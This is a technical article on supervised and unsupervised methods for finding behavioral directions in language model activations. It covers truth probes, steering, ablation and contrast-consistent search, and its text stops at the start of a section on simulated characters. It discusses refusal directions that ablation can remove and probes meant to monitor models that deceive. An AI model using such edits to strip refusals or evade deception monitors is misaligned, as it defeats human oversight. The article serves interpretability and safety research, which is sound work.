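# Supervised and unsupervised ways of extracting behavioral directions from language model activations

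## Activations, directions and five ways to find them

A language model is a neural network that continues a text, and it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, before producing each word. A behavioral direction is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a way of behaving, such as deceiving the user, flattering the user or refusing a request. Researchers have found that a single direction often separates cases in which a model behaves in a given way from cases in which it doesn't, and that shifting the activations along that direction sometimes switches the behavior on or off. Both findings matter for AI safety. A direction that detects deception could help monitor a model whose statements can't be trusted, and using a direction to change behavior takes far less computation than retraining the model.

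There are several ways to find such a direction. Supervised methods compute it from two labeled groups of examples, one with the behavior and one without. Unsupervised methods start from unlabeled examples and look for structure in their activations. Different methods often return different directions for the same model and behavior, and a direction that detects a behavior well may work poorly for changing it. The reasons are fairly easy to see once one knows what each method computes.

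### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector of numbers for each token, its embedding, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and in most models a further block of artificial neurons that works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed that no layer replaces the vector it receives. A layer takes its input through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. After layer l the vector for a token is therefore

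hₗ = h₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₗ

where h₀ is the embedding and each o is the output of one layer. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. It has d entries: a few hundred in small models, tens of thousands in large ones.

Researchers look for directions because there is no special reason for a single entry of an activation, such as number 1,017, to mean anything. Rotating the whole stream, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. This changes the individual entries, while a direction simply turns with the rotation. The stream also carries the outputs of far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons in the layers below the middle of a 50-layer model as the stream has dimensions. Their outputs have to share the space, so the directions for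 different things overlap, which is usually called superposition.

An activation belongs to one layer and one token, so every method has to specify both. *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) used the last token of the prompt by default, and sometimes the token that names the concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, scored every token of a text and kept the highest score. A model's "honesty direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction at one layer and one kind of token position.

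### The assumption that a behavior has a direction

A direction is a vector v of length one. The score of an activation h along it is the dot product h·v, which measures how far h extends along v. Every method below assumes that the behavior being studied has some direction v whose score rises as the behavior becomes more present. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) frames the assumption the same way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses a slightly different formulation, in which an activation is a sum of vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, one for each concept that the text brings up.

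Both formulations are called the "linear representation hypothesis", but they are not equivalent under superposition. If h is such a sum and v lies along c₁, then h·v equals the length of c₁ plus the overlaps c₂·v, c₃·v and so on. The score therefore changes when the other concepts change, even if the first concept stays the same.

The linear representation hypothesis goes back to word vectors, where the vector for "queen" was close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. A large share of the papers they sorted assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools.

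The strong form of the hypothesis, that everything a network represents is a direction, is false. Days of the week and months of the year lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit sums lie on a spiral in several other models. The weak form, that some things are directions, has plenty of support. The survey's positive cases include truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and persuasion in open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. But the weak form is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that success with one feature in one model lends little support to the next feature or the next model. Their example is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations were right 62 to 75% of the time when distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% of the time when distinguishing "my" stones from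 "yours". "Deception" is much less well defined than a game board, so a failure to find a direction for it may only mean that the experimenter's definition differs from the distinction the model makes. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) traces unreliable interventions to a related cause, behaviors that a straight line approximates poorly.

Park and colleagues, whose theory the survey reviews, split the hypothesis into three claims: inputs that differ only in one concept should differ within a shared subspace of activation space, a linear probe should be able to measure the concept, and adding a vector should be able to change it. They proved that the three claims unify under a suitable inner product (a rule for computing lengths and angles), but only for the last layer, just before the model picks its next token. Researchers usually look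 for behavioral directions in the middle layers, where no theorem guarantees that the direction for measuring a behavior is also the direction for changing it.

### Five formulas

Suppose a researcher has recorded activations at one layer, some from examples with the behavior (positives) and some from examples without it (negatives), and write μ₊ and μ₋ for the two averages. The simplest recipe subtracts one average from the other:

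v = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference of means needs two labeled groups and no fitting. Wu and colleagues call it DiffMean, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) call it mass-mean in *The Geometry of Truth*. With paired examples, it is usually called contrastive activation addition. Pairing changes which examples are used but not the formula, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. When two prompts share topic, length and wording and differ only in the behavior, subtraction cancels out what they share. If the groups differ in something besides the behavior, that difference becomes part of the direction v. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about superposition, noting that even when a concept has a direction, a finite contrastive dataset can yield one contaminated by co-occurring factors.

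The length of the raw difference also matters, because adding the whole vector moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. Scaling the vector to length one discards that information. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that a well-known study of refusal added the vector at full length but scaled it to length one for removal, and counted both results as evidence for a single refusal direction.

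A linear probe is a classifier. In its usual form, logistic regression, it assigns each activation a probability of being positive,

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and training picks the weights w and the offset b that minimize the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives. The probe direction is w scaled to length one. Like the difference of means it needs a label for every example, but it optimizes something, namely the separation of the labels. That brings a complication. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, as often happens, some plane will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, and the loss can then shrink forever as w grows. In that case, as Marks and Tegmark recall, the direction of w settles on the separator with the widest margin. Most people add a penalty on the length of w to keep it finite. The penalty has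 its own influence: from w = 0, with equally large groups, the first step of training points exactly along μ₊ − μ₋, and a very heavy penalty holds the probe near there. "The probe direction" is thus a range of directions, depending on a setting that papers do not always discuss.

Taking the difference between two means and training a probe both produce a list of d numbers, but Yao and colleagues treat the two lists as different kinds of object. If we rescale the activations so that every value on one axis doubles, the difference between the means also doubles on that axis, but the probe's weight there halves because it must produce the same score from larger numbers. Converting one list into the other requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles. Anyone who adds a probe's weight vector to an activation has made that choice, usually without mentioning it.

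The Fisher discriminant connects the two. It corrects the difference of means for the way activations vary within each class:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The matrix Σ is computed by subtracting from every activation the mean of its own class, then measuring how each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying the difference between the class means, μ₊ − μ₋, by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each class and more weight to those in which they vary little. Equivalently, one can first stretch and squeeze the space until each class forms a round cloud, which statisticians call whitening, and then take the line between the two centers, which is the best separating direction for round clouds. In the original coordinates, this direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Marks and Tegmark use this picture to prove that the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression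 agree when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. Estimating Σ takes a lot of data, because for d = 4,096 it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer examples than dimensions it has no inverse, so in practice people add a small constant to its diagonal first.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It takes the covariance matrix C of all the activations and returns the unit vector v that maximizes vᵀCv, the direction along which the activations vary most. This direction reflects the behavior only if the behavior is the largest source of variation in the data, which it often isn't. When Marks and Tegmark applied PCA to activations at the last word of true and false statements, the leading components sometimes captured the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed one cluster whether they were true or false. PCA also doesn't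 determine which way along v the behavior increases, since v and −v explain the same variance.

Linear artificial tomography (LAT), as Zou and colleagues named it, applies PCA to differences between paired activations instead of to the activations themselves, which removes whatever the two members of each pair share. The researcher first puts each example in a template that mentions the concept, along the lines of "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", and records the activations, by default at the last token. The researcher then groups the examples into pairs, typically between 5 and 128, subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, scales every difference to length one, and takes the first principal component. The pairs can be random for a concept such as truth, but for what Zou and colleagues call a function, such as honesty, each pair consists of the same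 text under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest.

The honesty version reverses the sign of every second difference before PCA. Standard PCA begins by subtracting the average, and if all the differences ran from dishonest to honest, this would remove the direction the researcher wants. Flipping half of them turns the constant shift into a spread, which PCA can find. The steering toolkit EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) offers two versions of pairwise PCA that differ on this point. One applies PCA to the differences as they are. The other subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which turns one member into plus half the difference and the other into minus half, so the average is already zero.

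The remaining recipe, the sparse autoencoder, learns a whole dictionary of directions at once. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of n entries, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(E h + b),  ĥ = D f + c

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the entries,

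|h − ĥ|² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

over a very large number of activations from ordinary text. The penalty keeps most entries at zero (some versions keep only the k largest instead), so each activation comes out as a short sum of columns of D. Each column is the direction of one dictionary feature. Without the penalty the dictionary would be arbitrary: as Yao and colleagues show, one could mix the entries in any invertible way, unmix them in the decoder, and rebuild the activations just as well. Sparsity rules out almost all such mixtures and leaves only reordering and changes of sign.

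A dictionary feature has two directions, which need not be the same. Wu and colleagues use the encoder's weights for the feature to detect and the decoder's column to steer. The best-known feature of this kind, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made the model bring up the bridge in its answers.

### Supervision as a matter of degree

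In practice, human knowledge of the answer enters these methods at several points, and the formula is only one of them. By formula alone, the difference of means, the probe and the Fisher discriminant are supervised, while PCA and sparse autoencoders are unsupervised.

Every example in the honesty pairs has a label, because the researcher wrote the two instructions and knows which one produced each activation. Nobody had to read the text to assign these labels. Zou and colleagues call the procedure fully unsupervised because the underlying text carries no labels for honesty, but most people would call a difference of means on the same activations supervised. It may be more accurate to say that the labels describe the prompt rather than the behavior. A model told to be dishonest may not be dishonest in the sense that matters, and the direction may represent the instruction. Random pairs under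 a template carry less information, but still some, because the template names the concept. When Zou and colleagues tested judgments of which of two scenarios is more pleasant, accuracy dropped greatly without the template.

It makes sense to avoid labels where possible because they import the annotators' errors. If a model contains information its annotators lack, the direction might end up tracking those errors. Contrast-consistent search, developed by Burns and colleagues, also aims to avoid labels. It uses pairs of opposite statements without marking which is true.

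Labels can also be used after a method has found its directions. PCA doesn't determine the sign of its direction, so both Zou and colleagues and Xu and colleagues choose it by checking which group scores higher. In one of their truthfulness experiments, Zou and colleagues used 25 labeled examples to choose the sign and the best layer. A sparse autoencoder takes more work, because someone has to identify the feature for the behavior among many thousands. Xu and colleagues let users search the automatic descriptions of features in plain language. Wu and colleagues have a variant that scores every feature on the labeled training set and keeps the best. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, lists the features most active on prompts with an instruction and those most active on the same prompts without it, then drops the features that appear in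 both lists. For the instruction to answer in JSON, this procedure discarded two highly active general programming features and left three whose descriptions mentioned JSON. Steering with those three gave valid answers 44%, 26% and 0% of the time, so a plausible description didn't guarantee an effect.

Bits give a rough measure of how much information such choices add. Fixing a sign takes one bit, choosing one layer out of 32 takes five, and choosing one feature from a dictionary of 16,384 takes fourteen. A probe, by contrast, fits thousands of real-valued weights to its labels. Labels used after an unlabeled step can therefore only select among the directions that step produced, and can't create a better one if none of those is any good.

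A method's name does not determine whether it is supervised. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the last step of LAT as either a supervised probe or PCA. PCA in Wu and colleagues' benchmark runs only on the positive examples, so someone must already have sorted the examples.

### Detecting, steering and ablating

The standard measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold and doesn't change with the length of v. Reversing the direction reverses that order, which turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

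To change a behavior, one edits activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction,

h′ = h + αv

at one layer or several, on some tokens or all of them. A positive α should strengthen the behavior and a negative one weaken it. The size of α is a matter of trial and error, and overdoing it ruins the text; Xie shows a constant push that made a model repeat the word "Since" over and over. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

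h′ = h − (h·v)v

If v is the difference of means, ablation makes the two class averages equal, and a theorem by Belrose and colleagues then implies that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. But ablation also sets every activation's component along v to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If that component is 30 for ordinary activations and 34 for refusing ones, ablation moves both to 0, a region the model may never have entered in training. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports such a case, in which ablation made a model produce nonsense.

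The two edits test whether a direction plays a causal role. A sufficiency test adds the direction and checks whether the behavior appears, while a necessity test ablates it and checks whether the behavior declines. Zou and colleagues call for a stricter sufficiency test, which removes the concept completely, puts the direction back, and checks whether the behavior recovers. They compare this test to rescue experiments in genetics, and their necessity test to lesion studies in neuroscience. They treat accurate detection as evidence only of correlation.

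Neither test is conclusive. A large enough push might produce refusals through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, and an ablation might reduce a behavior simply because it damaged the model. Measuring side effects, the changes in a model's outputs on unrelated text, can reveal such damage. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both edits to test whether a refusal direction is relevant, but explicitly cautions that they do not establish causal mediation, which would mean that the model's own refusals are produced through the direction.

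### A worked example

The methods give different directions even in an artificial two-dimensional example. The example has equal numbers of positives and negatives, with means that differ by μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 0). Within each class, the activations are Gaussian with covariance Σ = [[4, 1.8], [1.8, 1]], so the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9.

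For Gaussian classes with equal spread, AUROC equals Φ(Δ / (σ√2)), where Δ is the gap between the classes' average scores, σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difference of means points along the first axis, where Δ = 2 and σ = 2, so its AUROC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

For the Fisher discriminant, multiplying the inverse of Σ by (2, 0) gives a vector proportional to (1, −1.8), or (0.49, −0.87) at length one. The second axis gets a negative weight, even though the two classes have the same average there, because the second coordinate is correlated with the noise in the first. Each unit on the second axis goes with 1.8 units on the first, so subtracting 1.8 times the second coordinate cancels most of that noise. Along the unit vector, the gap between the class means shrinks from 2 to 0.97, but the standard deviation falls further,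 from 2 to 0.42, so the AUROC rises to Φ(1.62) = 0.95. With unlimited data and no penalty, a logistic probe would find the same direction, which is 61 degrees from the difference of means.

Suppose that only the first axis drives the behavior and later layers don't use the second. A unit push along the difference of means moves the first coordinate by 1. A unit push along the Fisher direction moves it by only 0.49, and the rest of the push moves the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the behavior and, in a real model, might disturb something else. The Fisher direction does even worse in ablation. Removing the difference of means closes the gap between the classes entirely, while removing the Fisher direction leaves 1.53 of the original gap of 2 along the first axis, and a detector on what remains would still reach an AUROC of 0.71. By the necessity test, the Fisher direction would therefore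 look less important than the difference of means, even though it is the better detector.

These results depend on the assumption about the first axis. If later layers instead responded to the combination (1, −1.8), a unit push along the Fisher direction would have about twice the effect of a unit push along the difference of means. The activations and their labels would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an intervention.

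PCA on all the activations uses the total covariance, which includes the gap between the classes and equals [[5, 1.8], [1.8, 1]]. Its first component lies 21 degrees from the first axis and reaches an AUROC of 0.73, which is respectable for a method without labels. Now suppose the activations also have a third axis with variance 9 that is unrelated to the behavior, such as the topic of the text. The largest variance in the first two dimensions is 5.7, so the first component switches to the third axis and the AUROC drops to 0.5. Using labels to choose among the components can help, because the second component is the old first one, but using them only to fix the sign of the first component can't, because the AUROC is 0.5 with either sign.

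Pairing examples at random does not help either. The difference of two independent draws has exactly twice the covariance of a single draw, ignoring the scaling to length one, so PCA on these differences returns the same third axis. If both members of each pair share a topic, the third axis cancels. If each pair also has one positive and one negative example, and the signs of the differences alternate, the first component lies 18 degrees from the first axis.

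| Direction | Angle to first axis | AUROC | Effect of a unit push on first axis | Class gap on first axis removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0° | 0.76 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Fisher discriminant, logistic probe | 61° | 0.95 | 0.49 | 24% |
| PCA, two axes | 21° | 0.73 | 0.93 | 87% |
| PCA, with the third axis | 90° | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| PCA on pairs that share the third axis | 18° | 0.73 | 0.95 | 91% |

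The labeled methods exclude the third axis completely only with unlimited data. With 50 examples in each class, the estimated gap between the means along that axis has a standard deviation of 0.6. An error of that size tilts the difference of means by about 17 degrees toward the topic axis. A real activation space has thousands of such axes.

PCA's failure depends on the units. Dividing every value on the third axis by three loses no information, but it reduces that axis's variance to 1 and returns the first component to where it was. This reflects a distinction that Yao and colleagues draw between the two methods. Unlike the difference of means, PCA needs an inner product, which it uses to rank directions by variance.

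## True and false statements: the first comparison of labeled and unlabeled methods

Researchers first compared labeled and unlabeled methods on truth in 2022 and 2023. Simple facts are easy to label, since anyone can check whether Tokyo is in Japan. But a truth direction would be most useful where nobody can check the answer, so the comparison began with a method that uses no labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

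*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which answers yes-no questions using only a model's activations. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researcher first turns every question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but neither is labeled. The researcher then runs the model on both and records the activation at the last token of each, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

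The most obvious difference between h⁺ and h⁻ is the last word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". After this normalization, the two groups have the same center.

A linear probe, with the same formula as in logistic regression, then gives each activation a probability p of being true. Since there are no labels to fit, training minimizes the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

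consistency = [p(h⁺) − (1 − p(h⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(h⁺), p(h⁻)}²

The consistency penalty pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. Alone, it would let the probe output 0.5 for everything. The confidence penalty prevents this by adding 0.25 to the loss for such a pair. The confidence penalty alone would let the probe output 0 for everything, but the consistency penalty for that pair is 1. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a total loss of only 0.01. Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average p(h⁺) and 1 − p(h⁻) and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

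This procedure doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". A probe that confidently labels every falsehood true and every truth false has the same loss as one that labels them all correctly. Burns and colleagues mention that conjunctions of statements could in principle determine the sign without labels, but in their evaluations they tried both signs on each test set and reported the better result. This takes only one bit of supervision per test set, but it also means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

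They tested six models on ten datasets covering the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of a text or common sense, all recast as questions with two possible answers. The averages here exclude one model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. The baseline was zero-shot prompting, which asks the model directly and takes the answer it gives the higher probability. Its accuracy was 62.8%, or 67.2% after calibration, which shifts the threshold so that each answer comes up equally often. CCS reached 71.2%, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. CCS therefore did better than prompting but missed much of what a labeled probe could find in the same activations. The gain varied by model. CCS raised accuracy on T5 from 58.8% with calibrated prompting to 71.5%, but lowered it on RoBERTa from 64.3% to 62.1%. On GPT-J, the only one of the six with the decoder-only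 design of most current chatbots, CCS reached 61.7% and the labeled probe 78.1%.

CCS was meant to recover what a model knows even when its answers are wrong. To test this, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy stayed above 82%. They also found that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model imitating the errors.

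Their result with PCA turned out to matter more. The first principal component of the differences h⁺ − h⁻, taken after normalization, reached 70.1%, about one point below CCS. PCA can find the truth direction here because "yes" is the right answer to about half of the questions, so the differences already point toward truth for some questions and away from it for others, without the flipping that Zou and colleagues needed for their honesty pairs. PCA does not use the consistency of truth, so most of the accuracy must come from the pairs and the normalization.

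### What else is consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the two penalties don't single out truth, because a probe can bring both to zero by tracking any yes-no property of a question. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of words, with g equal to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. It would output g for the "Yes" version of the question and 1 − g for the "No" version. The consistency penalty is then [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = 0, and the confidence penalty is also 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0.

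A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Start from any trained probe and replace p with 1 − p for both members of every pair where its answer differs from g. The answers are now g, and the loss is exactly what it was before. (This requires a symmetric version of the confidence penalty, since the original slightly favors low probabilities.)

Both theorems are about which probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the parity of the word count from real activations, and even if one can, training may never find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the feature training does find depends on the prompt, the optimizer and the model, none of which guarantees that the feature is knowledge.

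Their experiments show that this is a practical problem. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews in the usual contrast pairs and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review. CCS, PCA and the clustering algorithm k-means all fell to 50% accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews. PCA and k-means instead sorted the reviews by the random word with 100% accuracy, and so did CCS from many of its 50 random starting points. The CCS result is surprising because both members of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that responded only to the word would give them the same probability and incur the full consistency penalty. CCS must have found a direction for a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Truth also depends on a combination, since a statement is true when the label matches the review.

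A more realistic distractor was an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then stated at random that she found the review positive or negative. The unlabeled methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained information about sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction may have nothing to do with Alice's beliefs and may only reflect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned version of T5, where the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

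In a third version, the prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it didn't state her opinion on the text itself. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. Ordinary changes in wording also had an effect. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the unlabeled methods did better on Chinchilla when the prompt asked for a literal reading of the question. Without labels, a researcher can't tell which wording to trust.

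Farquhar and colleagues propose sanity checks based on these experiments. Before claiming that a method finds knowledge, one should add a distractor (a feature other than knowledge) to the prompts and measure how well the method predicts both the distractor and the correct answer. The method passes if its accuracy on the answer doesn't drop and its accuracy on the distractor stays at chance. One could also compare a new method with plain PCA. In every case Farquhar and colleagues examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, which again suggests that the consistency penalty contributes little.

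It is less clear whether a better unlabeled method could avoid the problem. Burns suggested that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. They argue that representing the beliefs of many people and groups helps a model predict internet text, and that each of these sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. It seems hard to answer that argument only by adding more consistency conditions.

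### Simple facts with labels

*The Geometry of Truth* used labeled statements so simple that the models almost certainly knew whether they were true. Marks and Tegmark wrote the statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of two numbers. They added versions with "not" and joined statements with "and" or "or". To test whether a "truth direction" merely separates probable from improbable text, they also built a control set of text that was neither true nor false, ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. The negated statements also help distinguish truth from probability, because among negated Spanish translations, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement have a correlation of −0.89.

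If a probe detects truth, it should also work on statements of a different kind. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B and 70B using only comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than"). The probes were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, whether they were trained with logistic regression, the difference of means or CCS. Probes trained on the control text did worse than chance on some of the sets where true statements are improbable, which is further evidence that the probes trained on comparisons detect truth rather than probability.

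In a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, while their negated versions separated along another, roughly at right angles to it. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but shared a direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature could explain this, perhaps a close association between two words. "Paris" and "France" are associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish association from truth. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two, and probes trained this way transferred better.

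Some of the performance that one might credit to the formula therefore came from choosing the examples well. On the larger models, the three methods were about equally good at classifying statements. They differed much more when Marks and Tegmark used the directions to change the model's answers.

To find out where to intervene, the researchers ran the model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and on the same prompt with "Toronto", then copied single activations from the true version into the false one. The copied activations affected the answer at the city name, the last word of the statement, the punctuation after it, and the very end of the prompt. They then gave the model two Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE and a third without a mark, and shifted the activations at the end of the third statement along each direction. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a score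 of 1 means the model called a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse.

| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
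| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
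| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference of means is far ahead on the 13B model, but on the 70B model its lead is small in one direction and disappears in the other. The popular summary that it is "more causal" than a probe therefore holds mainly for the smaller model.

Part of the lead may also come from the length of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it moves the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the vector's own probe. For the difference of means, this gives the full vector μ₊ − μ₋. For logistic regression, it gives a vector along the probe direction, with the length of μ₊ − μ₋ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, where the angle is 61 degrees, the probe's vector would have a length of 0.97 instead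 of 2 and would move activations only 0.47 along the first axis. The scaling is reasonable, but it automatically gives a shorter vector to a probe direction that is good at canceling noise.

In the last two rows, adding the difference of means between likely and unlikely text moved false statements most of the way to TRUE in both models, even though this direction is a poor classifier of truth. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish translations used for this test, so a push toward "probable" might easily look like a push toward "true". They list the direction's effectiveness as an open question. The result shows how a sufficiency test can succeed with a direction for something other than truth.

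Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had found a similar ranking in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head in a LLaMA model, using right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted the outputs of those heads at every token by a multiple of the standard deviation along the chosen direction. On Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Shifting along the difference of means worked better than shifting along the probe weights or the CCS direction. However, they tuned the strength of the shift separately for each direction, so it is unclear how the directions would rank if their side effects were equal. Unlike Marks and Tegmark, they tested the directions on the same kind of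 question they had used to find them.

### Later tests of the truth direction

All of these results come from models that are now several generations old, and CCS is now used mostly as a baseline and a cautionary example. Researchers still study how far a truth direction transfers, whichever method produced it.

Negation was the first obstacle. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023) that both labeled and unlabeled probes failed in basic ways on LLaMA 30B. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in *Truth is universal* (2024) that affirmative and negated statements separate along different directions in several LLaMA and Gemma models, and concluded that truth occupies a plane instead of a line. If so, a probe trained only on affirmative statements would fail on negated ones.

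Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the failures to the models. They trained four kinds of labeled probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, though a nearly useless detector could reach that. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upward, the kind of probe made almost no difference. The results support the idea that the directions for affirmative and negated statements move closer together in more capable models, as *The Geometry of Truth* had suggested for larger models, but they don't show that the directions coincide.

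In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also transferred to statements joined by "and", but transfer to statements joined by "or" was weaker on three of the topics. Using a probe to screen the model's answers to trivia questions modestly raised the share that were correct, from 55% of all answers to 64% of the 80% that the probe accepted. Bao and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the direction to produce its answers.

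Truth directions generalize less well across conversational formats than across logical forms. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that a truth direction transfers well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones. Probes for lying, rather than for false statements, have separate problems.

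*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that no probe, linear or not, can even in principle be right about every English sentence. Its example is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe scores the sentence as true, the sentence is false, and if the probe scores it as false, the sentence is true. The argument is a version of Tarski's theorem that a rich enough language can't define its own truth. When Jansma tried such sentences on a small Qwen model, a probe with 94% accuracy on ordinary statements gave them scores across the whole range. The argument is sound, but it rules out only a perfect detector. A probe that failed just on sentences about itself would be good enough for any practical purpose.

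### A scholar from the year 1500

Farquhar and colleagues had worried that a method might find the beliefs of a simulated character. In a related test, researchers can use labeled probes to check whether the truth direction tracks the character's beliefs or the facts when a model plays someone who believes falsehoods.

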